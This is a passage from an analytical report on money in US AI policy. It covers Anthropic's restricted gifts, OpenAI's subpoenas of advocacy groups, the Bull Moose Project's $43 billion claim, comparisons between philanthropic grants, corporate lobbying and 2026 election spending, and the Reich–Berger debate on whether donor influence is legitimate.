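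The condition came out two months later, after Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had restricted the gift. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* admits that Transformer had got this wrong too. It argues that the confusion probably helped Public First Action, because the group could attract other donors and reassure nervous politicians by looking like a match for Leading the Future, even though it couldn't spend Anthropic's money on campaigns.

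Here the lack of disclosure made safety groups look stronger than they were, the opposite of what critics usually suspect. It was still misleading, and both Anthropic and Public First Action had two months to correct the news reports. Anthropic has since improved its disclosure. When it gave another $20 million in July, it stated that neither gift could influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office (Anthropic, 2026).

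The condition restricts the group less than it seems. Lawyers have usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep political activity below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's first $20 million on public education, it could in principle spend almost $20 million of other donors' money on elections and stay within that limit. The line between education and election spending is also unclear. The group ran an advertisement that praised Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and asked voters to urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". The advertisement may count as education because it didn't tell anyone how to vote.

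### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has also used a court case to try to trace its critics' money. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought two subpoenas from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). One was for Encode and the other was for Calvin himself. Encode was then supporting SB 53, California's AI safety bill.

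The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a news report that OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, and any communications with Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed. In October, after SB 53 had become law, he publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation.

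Tyler Johnston received a nearly identical subpoena for The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI demanded all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

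Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were routine fact-finding in the Musk case and that sending a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. He said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only submitted comments on how it could fit with other standards.

Kwon had a point about funding. If a rival is suing a company and a nonprofit supports the rival in court, the company has a fair reason to ask whether the rival funds the nonprofit, and Encode's Form 990 wouldn't have told OpenAI. But a list of donors would have answered that question. Demanding an advocacy group's conversations with lawmakers and reporters goes much further, and a small nonprofit may stay out of the next fight over a bill if joining could mean paying lawyers and handing over its emails. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the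 subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders are uneasy about OpenAI.

### Do attacks teach donors to hide?

A wealthy donor who followed these disputes could conclude that publishing grants is a mistake. Open Philanthropy published its grants and became the main target, while donors who gave less visibly attracted much less attention.

It is hard to show that Open Philanthropy itself drew this conclusion. Karnofsky did expect opponents to use its disclosures, but he wrote in 2016, seven years before Politico's investigation, and most of his argument was about staff time. The summaries ended after that investigation and Cruz's letter, so the attacks could have contributed. Coefficient Giving's policy page doesn't explain why they ended, and the growth in its grants would be reason enough.

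Better evidence comes from other foundations, which the Trump administration pressured over different subjects. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), a watchdog, reviewed the websites of nearly 800 foundations in 2025 and found that almost 10% had removed potentially controversial content, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study Finds Widespread Self-Censorship in the Philanthropic Sector*. NCRP's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025) describes a foundation that rearranged its website to make pages on reproductive rights and racial justice harder to find, though it had once linked to them from its home page. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *70-Plus Foundations ‘Meet the Moment’ and Pledge to Increase Their Grants* (2025) reports that 10 of the 79 signers of a pledge to help nonprofits that had lost federal money would not let the organisers publish their names.

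Some donors hide when they feel threatened, but most of the foundations in the review had not removed anything. Changing a home page also hides fairly little, because a private foundation still has to list its grants in its tax return.

Effective altruists have become more open in some ways. Senior figures in the Trump administration made the movement a target in September 2026 (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). It then began trying to explain itself to the public, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Coefficient Giving has also published its plans for spending on AI. But a movement can give more interviews while publishing fewer of its grants.

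Tougher disclosure laws would put open donors at less of a disadvantage by making less open donors disclose too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger transparency rules on election spending, which could reveal the donors behind groups such as Public First Action. Rules limited to elections would still not cover a company's gift to a think tank, the payment most like Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and RAND.

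The choice of giving vehicle will matter more as Anthropic's founders and employees start to give away their fortunes. If they use private foundations, reporters can find their grants in tax returns, though often more than a year late. If they use donor-advised funds and publish nothing, a reporter trying to learn who funded a think tank's AI work may find only the name of the fund's sponsor.

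## How large is this money beside industry's?

The largest figure in the dispute, $43 billion, comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, published in June 2026 by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It portrays effective altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic as a single political operation. The donors have not yet given away most of that money, and most of what they have given had nothing to do with AI.

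### What is in the $43 billion?

Bull Moose Project's total of $43.7 billion combines $5.9 billion that the donors have "deployed" with $37.8 billion that they have pledged. The pledged part, 86% of the total, matches an estimate of what Anthropic's seven co-founders would give if they kept their promise to donate 80% of their wealth.

That estimate appeared three months earlier in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer used a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion, to put each pledge at roughly $5.4 billion. Without rounding, the total for all seven is $38.3 billion. Bull Moose's figure exactly matches the total from the rounded pledges, so it very likely came from Transformer. Transformer warned that the money might never appear, and that much of it could go to causes such as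 bed nets.

The pledge has since grown. It was worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to Pollard. That would raise the figure in Bull Moose's title to nearly $118 billion. Like the old figure, the new one doesn't measure funding for AI policy, because the founders haven't said how much they will give to it.

| Part of the total | Amount | Share of $43.7 billion |
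|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges, for any cause | $37.8 billion | 86% |
| Coefficient Giving's grants, for all causes | $3.9 billion | 9% |
| Other money "deployed" | $2.0 billion | 5% |
| *Within Coefficient Giving's grants:* AI, to the end of 2025 | about $0.7 billion | under 2% |
| *Within the AI grants:* CSET, RAND and Horizon | about $0.15 billion | 0.3% |

The AI row is an estimate. An overview on LessWrong, cited by Longterm Wiki, found that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety by the end of 2024, or 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given away. The $336 million is probably too low, since Coefficient Giving puts its 2024 commitments alone at $168 million. Adding the $351 million it committed in 2025 brings the total to almost $690 million, about 18% of the grants that Bull Moose counted. Most of the rest went to other causes, including malaria and farm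 animal welfare.

That proportion is changing fast, since Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026. Some of that money must be for later years, because The Next Web reports that about half of the $2 billion Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026 is a one-off $1 billion for global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Still, critics have much better grounds for treating Coefficient Giving as an AI funder in 2026 than they did in 2023.

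Policy spending is harder to isolate, because Coefficient Giving's totals cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" without a figure for policy. The best-known policy grants are $101.9 million to CSET, $28.5 million to RAND excluding biosecurity, and $14.7 million for Horizon and its first fellows, a total of $145 million over about seven years. Some of that money paid for work on biotechnology or China, and the total omits smaller policy groups. Even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be about 5% of the $5.9 billion.

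### Whose money did Bull Moose count?

The report covers effective altruist donors as well as Anthropic's founders, board members, investors and employees, a much wider group than the people who pay for AI policy work. The group includes Reid Hoffman, who invested in Anthropic, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who sits on Anthropic's board. Both were major Democratic donors for reasons that had little to do with AI, but the report includes their gifts in the $611 million it gives for the network's political giving.

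Moskovitz's share of the $611 million is $135 million. Much of that had little to do with AI either. In 2016, for example, when hardly any politicians were discussing AI, he promised $20 million to help Democrats defeat Donald Trump.

The Bull Moose Project's own press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, adds to the confusion. In it, Buzzetti, the Project's president, writes that the groups spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", which counts spending on bed nets in Africa as support for a left-wing cause. He also says that 99.8% of donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees went that way, while the report's summary applies the same percentage to the whole network's political gifts. These are different groups of people, so both figures are unlikely to be right.

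The 99.8% also excludes undisclosed gifts. Sam Bankman-Fried, whom the report lists among the funders, said in 2022 that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, but had kept the Republican gifts secret. He is not a reliable source, but if this is true, the network's giving was less one-sided than the percentage suggests.

### What the report gets right

Moskovitz's political giving is as partisan as Bull Moose claims. By its count, all $135 million went to Democrats. A Republican senator who learns that Moskovitz's foundation paid for an adviser can fairly ask about the adviser's politics, even though the fellowship money came from a separate budget and Horizon places fellows with both parties.

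The report is also right that the founders' fortunes could change the scale of the field. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly to prepare for "a potential wave of new philanthropic funding". It recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, so policy spending will probably rise too.

Bull Moose complains that the network is trying to copy California's SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, where Republicans control the legislatures. Such bills have a chance there only if they appeal to many Republicans, which makes it harder to believe that the network exists to help Democrats.

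### Who is behind the Bull Moose Project?

Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the New York Post's coverage of the report "deceptive". In *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, he objected that the Post quoted Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, on the dangers of "AI doomerism" without explaining who funded his group. Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future. Readers of the article therefore learned about only one side's donors.

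Heer also reported that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. He thought the report should have admitted its own part in the fight over AI policy.

These ties show the Project's sympathies, but not that an AI company paid for the report. Heer groups the Project with OpenAI's side of the dispute because their positions agree. Critics make the same weak inference when a grantee agrees with Moskovitz. The report's errors are a better reason to distrust it than the Project's ties.

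### Policy grants and federal lobbying in 2025

A fairer comparison is between donors' spending on AI policy and corporate lobbying in a single year, though no exact figure exists for either. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI in 2025, and its policy grants that year included grants of more than $1 million each to the Center for a New American Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI. If between a tenth and a quarter of the total went to policy, its policy spending was about $35 million to $88 million.

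Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in the same year. Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together reported roughly $70 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, including taxes, privacy and competition law, and the companies' reports don't break down the spending by subject. The amount spent on AI was therefore smaller, perhaps much smaller.

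On these numbers, the philanthropists' policy grants were probably many times larger than what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on lobbying, and may have been larger than what the four biggest companies spent on lobbying about AI. Defenders of the donors often assume that industry lobbying is far larger than the grants, which is wrong on the same numbers.

Corporate lobbying money and foundation grants pay for different things. A company's lobbyist can ask a senator to delete a paragraph from a bill, but a private foundation can't legally earmark a grant for that, and many of its policy grants pay for research that legislators never read. The lobbying figures leave out trade associations' own spending and companies' gifts to think tanks, which are mostly unpublished and are the closest corporate equivalent to the grants.

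Some critics use a larger total for the philanthropists. Pirate Wires counts $1.25 billion from six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism in 2025. Most of that must have come from Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion that year across all its causes. Comparing the $1.25 billion with companies' lobbying would repeat Bull Moose's mistake. A comparable total for industry would include everything the companies and their owners gave to hospitals, universities and the arts.

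### The 2026 elections

Elections are the only area where both camps spent money on the same thing and had to report much of it. The groups' announced totals are still a poor guide to their election spending, because they combine pledges with payments and election money with money for other advocacy.

| Group | Where the money came from | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Technology executives, investors and companies | Over $140 million announced by April 2026 | Elections |
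| Build American AI | Leading the Future's network; donors not disclosed | $10 million for one campaign | Advertising about policy |
| Meta's own committees | Meta | About $65 million planned | Mostly state elections |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $40 million | Public education and policy only |
| Public First Action | Other donors, mostly unnamed | About $60 million by June 2026 | Policy and elections |
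| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers and others | $11.7 million | Policy and elections |

Reported totals for Leading the Future, for example, vary widely. The $140 million comes from the group's own announcement, reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Pigman's *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* put the total at $125 million for the second half of 2025 alone. But Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) cited a count of just over $75 million by June from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. Much of the difference was probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid, and not all of it arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, according to Curi.

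AI political groups spent much less on candidates than they raised. In July, The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) described a flood of money from AI companies and their backers. After the election, Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reported that AI super PACs on both sides had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is well under half of the more than $200 million that the two main networks said they had raised by July, according to *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC analysis on Rep. Ted Lieu's congressional website.

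The two sides seem to have spent fairly similar amounts on federal candidates. Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million by June, according to Michigan Public, and Stan puts the group's general-election spending at about $10 million. That makes roughly $34 million, plus anything it spent on primaries over the summer. Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because the safety total includes gifts made directly to candidates, but they don't support the claim that industry far outspent the safety side in these races.

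The $79 million excludes state races, and counting them could change the comparison. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes both camps competing in those races too. Meta planned to spend most of its $65 million on them, and the safety side is not known to have had a state budget of that size.

Almost none of the safety side's election money is known to be philanthropic. A private foundation such as Good Ventures is not allowed to spend on elections. Anthropic is a company, and its $40 million could not go to elections anyway. The known donors were mostly individuals. Curi names one of them, Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research, a laboratory that depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. Bhatt gave his own money. Some critics will say that Moskovitz paid for the donation indirectly, but the same reasoning would attribute Microsoft engineers' political gifts to Microsoft.

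Anthropic's gifts should be compared with Build American AI's spending, because both pay for advocacy outside elections. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), Build American AI would run advertisements for the industry's legislative agenda. Heer, citing WIRED, notes that it also paid for a social media campaign in which marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Anthropic's $40 million is four times the $10 million budget of the group's only campaign with a public budget. Build American AI has probably spent more than $10 million, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

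If the question is whether AI companies are trying to buy policy, Anthropic's money counts as industry money. Critics who add it to Moskovitz's grants to show the power of philanthropists, as Bull Moose does, are counting money from one of the world's largest AI companies as philanthropy.

### Company-funded fellows and Eric Schmidt

The charge that donors placed staff in Congress does not concern election spending, so the closest comparison is with others who pay for congressional staff. In December 2023, two months after its investigation of Open Philanthropy, Politico reported that technology companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to fund congressional fellows who worked on AI. The fellows came through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

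The companies have a more direct conflict of interest. Google and Microsoft sell AI products, so a weak law could save them money straight away, while Moskovitz's interest came from one investment and a set of beliefs. The companies funded fellows through the scientific association, as Open Philanthropy did through Horizon. Tim Stretton's rule, that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funders have policy interests, would bar both groups of fellows from working on AI.

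Horizon may still have mattered more, because it recruited specifically for AI and biosecurity and placed fellows with Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation. Companies also funded fellows, so Open Philanthropy was not alone in paying for congressional advice, but the two groups of fellows may not have had equal influence.

Critics also liken Horizon to the network of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Politico reported in December 2022 that he had helped fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. While investing in AI companies, Schmidt had also chaired the national commission on AI on which Jason Matheny sat. Chairing it gave Schmidt a formal role in advising the government, which Moskovitz never had.

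The comparison is a good one because both men made fortunes in technology, invested in AI and gave money that paid the salaries of people in government. It weakens the claim that Open Philanthropy's method was new, although critics of Horizon can reply that they objected to Schmidt as well. It also shows how hard it is to separate "industry" money from "philanthropy". Schmidt's foundation has funded AI safety research, so a researcher could count his giving as either, and the choice would change both totals.

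### Why totals mislead

Open Philanthropy paid $2.87 million for the first 15 Horizon fellows, or about $191,000 each. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million on one congressional primary, opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. That would have paid for 42 fellows. Congress had so little AI expertise in 2023 that one extra adviser in a senator's office could matter far more than another week of television advertisements, yet the adviser's pay would barely change any spending total.

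Political influence can cost very little. Jeff Alstott's licensing plan and RAND's drafts for Biden's executive order probably took little more than a few researchers' time, so a ranking of political influence by spending would put both near the bottom.

This advantage shrinks as the field grows. A senator who could find only one AI expert in 2023 can now choose among many, including people from AI companies, universities and rival think tanks. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has risen about sixfold since 2024, but its influence on any one office has probably risen much less.

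Large sums spent by opposing sides can cancel out. Public First, on the AI safety side, spent about $15 million to support Bores, almost twice what Leading the Future, on the industry side, spent to defeat him, Stan reports. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. By Sledge's count, this one contest took $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries.

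The industry did no better where it faced less opposition. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Voters disliked data centres so much that a candidate could lose votes by accepting the industry's help.

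Money can also influence candidates before it is spent. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June after passing $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A candidate who expects to face that money may drop a proposal before the group buys any advertisements. Jacob Eliosoff, the investor who gave to candidates of both parties, told Curi that he stepped in because he feared candidates would keep quiet in this way. The $79 million total doesn't measure this effect, and the election results don't show how common it was.

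The philanthropists' share of a field's funding is more informative than their total spending, because a safety researcher they turn down has few other places to go. Coefficient Giving probably supplied well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. In an October 2025 post that Transformer quotes, it acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of this funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

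## Is donor influence on AI policy legitimate?

A few rich people would still have chosen which dangers of AI American officials learned about first even if every donor had been sincere, every grant had been public and no grantee had ever changed a sentence to please a funder. Nobody elected Dustin Moskovitz, and voters who dislike his priorities can't remove him. The donors can't answer this objection by disproving charges of bribery, secrecy or greed.

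### Reich and Berger on big philanthropy

In his book *Just Giving* (2018), Stanford political theorist Rob Reich developed the general form of the objection, which is that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence, however kind the donor is. A Publishers Weekly review of the book quotes his view that charitable giving is often "an exercise of power and plutocratic voice that warrants democratic scrutiny".

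Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations, because they can spend twenty years on an idea that may fail, while politicians have to think about the next election and companies about profit. He calls this role "discovery", according to Stanford PACS's *Just Giving*, a summary from his own university. The foundation pays for an experiment, collects the evidence and then asks the public or a legislature to adopt the idea. Legislators can refuse, and voters can replace legislators who choose badly, so the donor gains legitimacy by leaving the decision to somebody accountable.

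On 9 July 2026 Reich debated Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. The two have been having this argument for about 15 years. Reich sat on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy separated from it, and Coefficient Giving funds Asterisk.

Berger started out at GiveWell, helping people who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. He sees a billionaire's grant as a larger version of the same act, in which people use their own money to pursue their own idea of a good world. He argued that a liberal society should leave room for that, and he found Reich's demand for public justification "almost imperial".

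His other argument was about those whom markets and elections neglect. The children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections, and their families have too little money to interest drug companies. Farm animals have no vote, and people who would move to a city if it built more homes can't vote there yet. Berger also told Smith that "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but no majority behind them, are the right ones for philanthropy.

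Reich answered with a story about Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising and decided to try the curriculum in the United States. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but not the money to act on them. He accepted that donors want to express their values, but asked why that entitles them to tax subsidies, legal protection, foundations that can last forever and very little accountability.

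The subsidy is large. For example, a donor who pays 35% tax on income and 24% on capital gains might own listed shares worth $1 million that cost her almost nothing. If she sells them, she keeps $760,000. If she gives them to charity, she owes no tax on the gain and can deduct $1 million from her income, which saves her $350,000. The gift therefore costs her $410,000 and costs the public $590,000 in lost tax. Berger didn't dispute that the system favours the rich, and said the subsidy for a donor in the top bracket can approach two dollars for every dollar of the donor's own.

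In the book, Reich proposed abolishing the deduction for charitable gifts, according to The Hedgehog Review (2019). Abolishing it might be good tax policy but would do little about influence, because Moskovitz could still afford to pay for every Horizon fellow out of taxed income. The subsidy gives taxpayers a good reason to demand disclosure and minimum spending from foundations, as it does with churches and hospitals, but it doesn't show that grants for AI policy are worse than other grants.

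Reich's argument about power therefore has to stand without the tax point. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Plutocrats or Pluralists?* doubts that the plutocracy he describes exists, and notes that his idea of equality includes an "equal opportunity for political influence". Taken literally, that standard is impossibly high, since newspaper owners, union leaders and famous actors also have more influence than most people. But Reich's argument requires only that rich donors have far more influence than other citizens, and that someone accountable should be able to check what they do with it.

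### Testing the arguments on AI policy

Berger's appeal to liberty is much more convincing for bed nets, which a family can decline, than for AI policy, because a company can't decline a licensing law. Reich said in the debate that the more a philanthropist tries to change public policy or build up the state, the greater the danger of becoming "a plutocratic force". He was talking about projects to reform government, but his warning applies at least as well to the grants to CSET, RAND and Horizon.

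The appeal to neglect is stronger. People outside the United States would suffer from a catastrophe that an American AI company caused, and they can't vote for the officials who regulate it. Neither can future generations. Few other people were paying for work on the problem when Open Philanthropy started. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts total donations to the field in 2017 at about $9 million. (80,000 Hours gives career advice, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

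But AI harms other than extinction are neglected too. A job applicant rejected by biased software may never find out why and has no lobbyist, so Berger's reasoning would also support Deborah Raji's priorities. The reasoning also becomes weaker as a cause becomes popular. By September 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so this is no longer a minority view.

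Some of the donors' work closely fits Reich's idea of discovery. They paid for Cybench, a Stanford test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests. National AI safety institutes have since adopted tests of this kind, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). A government can inspect such a test, try it on a model and drop it if it doesn't work. A legislature would probably have taken years to fund the first version.

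Licensing is harder to test. Nobody can run a small pilot to see whether it prevents extinction, and if no catastrophe follows, voters can't tell whether the rule worked or the danger never existed. Reich made a similar point about effective altruists' estimates of effects many generations ahead, most of which he called guesswork. Officials judging such a policy have to rely heavily on experts, so it matters a great deal who pays those experts.

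In 2023 Open Philanthropy funded both RAND, whose staff promoted licensing, and Horizon, whose fellows advised offices that would assess such proposals. 80,000 Hours reports that many people at government AI safety institutes came from nonprofits and got their experience through grant-funded fellowships or research programmes.

The best defence is that without these advisers, a senator's office would have depended more on experts from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, who had more to gain from the outcome. That was a good reason to accept the fellows in 2023, but not to keep the arrangement forever. It also doesn't excuse Jeff Alstott's wish to keep his licensing plan off the public internet, because a petitioner in Reich's sense has to petition in public.

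Elected officials kept the final decision and often went against the donors' grantees. Congress never passed a licensing requirement, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order after winning an election. In one of the most democratic episodes of the dispute, the Senate publicly and almost unanimously rejected a federal ban on state AI laws. 80,000 Hours lists the campaign against that ban among the field's influential work that relied on philanthropy. If philanthropy helped persuade the senators, the donors did what Reich thinks petitioners should do.

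His test doesn't cover proposals that never reached a legislature. Although Congress can reject a licensing plan, it can't adopt a plan for auditing hiring software if nobody had the money to write a good one. The objection to the donors is strongest here, because their choices helped decide which ideas reached Congress with experts, reports and draft text, and elections are a very weak check on those choices.

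### How much the field depends on one funder

A funder's power to set the agenda depends on how many other funders there are. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, roughly estimates how much the main philanthropic funders of AI safety give. The estimates cover technical research as well as policy, and count some money twice when one funder gives to another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
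|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $30 million | about $60 million |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72% to about 56% on these figures, even though its spending more than doubles. The field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but from a very high level.

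People inside the field have complained for years about how concentrated its funding is. Todd (2025) wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* that one donor often supplied 80% of a grantee's budget, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation". He estimated that groups in the categories Good Ventures had stopped funding could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money. He thought these groups had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did in a recent grant round at Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

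The decisions also rest with very few people. Hazell (2026), who had just left an AI governance job at Coefficient Giving, guessed in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It once approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable when AI is moving this fast, but a public agency that gave away money this way would be under strong pressure to justify it.

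Grantees notice how much depends on these few people. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He compares the funder's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He considers a funder too dominant if nobody else could become a grantee's main supporter after it left, and he thinks this is true for many grantees. Lewars acknowledges that he would gain if donors took his advice, because he runs an advisory firm for donors and manages a fund of his own. He also works largely on global health and doesn't say which field those meetings were in. Even so, his anecdote is some of the most direct evidence that grantees try to guess what this donor wants.

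The donors can also overrule their own experts. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several small areas, worth less than 5% of its annual grants, and told the affected groups that the decision did not reflect on the value of their work. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving wrote that some conservative groups "that might do influential and helpful work on AI policy" may not suit Good Ventures.

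That admission is better evidence for the conservatives' complaint than most of what they have published. The field's main adviser thought these groups might do good work, but its main donor might still not fund it. Coefficient Giving deserves credit for saying so and for sending other donors their way. But Republicans who ask why AI safety experts seem to lean left can now find part of the answer on the funder's own website.

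Lewars wants several large funders instead of one. He concedes that they might poach one another's staff, pay twice for the same work and make worse grants while they learn. The drawback he takes most seriously is the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project gets funded because just one funder misjudges it. If each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and five funders decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

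By the same arithmetic, having more funders also helps good ideas that most funders would miss. If each funder has a 10% chance of seeing the merit in an unfashionable proposal, having five funders raises its chances from 10% to 41%. For technical work that could be dangerous, the greater chance of funding a bad idea may matter more. In policy research, a bad report mostly wastes money, and an elected official still has to act on it before it becomes policy, so having more funders is probably worth the extra mistakes.

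### Will AI fortunes widen the base?

Money from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could end Coefficient Giving's dominance. Berger said in Asterisk that he expected new donors to defer to organisations like his well under half the time, and that the OpenAI Foundation would not defer at all.

Nobody knows how much money will come. Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledge by Anthropic's founders is voluntary and revocable, and that the company's giving depends on its share price. Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year assumes that donors give 10% of their charitable assets annually. Reich pointed out that in earlier booms even the wealthy gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, the annual total would be under $6 billion for all causes.

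If a tenth of the money went to AI safety, the field would gain between $0.6 billion and $3.7 billion a year. The higher figure is twice what the bulletin's funders expect to give in 2026. At that figure, fortunes from AI companies would supply about two-thirds of the field's money if those funders kept giving at their 2026 rate.

More donors would give, but many would have the same financial interest. Most of Moskovitz's past giving came from Facebook shares, and the main complaint about it concerned his beliefs. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience team. If the foundation paid for advisers on AI law, George Stigler's theory of capture by a regulated industry would apply almost directly.

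Anthropic's employees are a more hopeful case. Reich thinks giving by large numbers of people should spread power out, and thousands of employees who chose for themselves would disagree about a lot, including Anthropic. Some might even fund groups that want to shut it down. But they work for the same company and own its shares, and many will be busy and new to philanthropy.

Reich's advice to donors is hard to reconcile with his own theory. He said that wealthy donors want to be effective, to spend their money within their lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He advised them to give to organisations that pool donors' money, including Coefficient Giving. That may be the best way to get money out of investment accounts quickly, but it would also strengthen the organisation that already has the most power in AI safety, so Lewars gives the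 better advice.

### Remedies

The easiest reform would be to have witnesses name their funders when they testify. House rules already require witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not grants from private foundations or companies. Congress could require every witness to name any funder that paid for work on the subject of the hearing or supplied more than, say, 5% of the budget of the witness's organisation. The rule should also cover draft laws that outside experts send to congressional staff, or it would miss documents like Alstott's plan.

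Disclosure would address David Skaggs's complaint about masked ties and expose corporate gifts to think tanks. But it would not remove the selection effect, because a senator who learned that Coefficient Giving funds all three witnesses would still hear only from those three.

Tim Stretton proposes keeping fellows off subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. This would directly address the problem of funders paying people who advise lawmakers on policies the funders have an interest in. But Congress would immediately lose most of its AI fellows, and many offices would turn to lobbyists instead. A narrower rule would do less damage. Fellows could explain the technology and check other people's claims, but not draft or negotiate a bill that their funder has publicly supported or that regulates a company in which the funder owns shares. Offices would have to disclose who funds their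 fellows before they could apply this rule.

More varied donors would help most with dependence. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. If a group won't let one donor supply more than half of its budget, every dollar from somebody else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures, so new donors can have a lot of influence with fairly small gifts. Coefficient Giving also estimates that the grants it recommends to other donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own next-best AI safety grants, partly because Good Ventures has passed over some good ones.

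Coefficient Giving's staff advise more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and build lists of suggested grants for them. If those donors mostly follow the lists, a grantee may have ten donors and still depend on one organisation's opinion. Donors who want to make up for what Coefficient Giving overlooks need to get some of their advice elsewhere, preferably from people who think AI is unlikely to cause human extinction.

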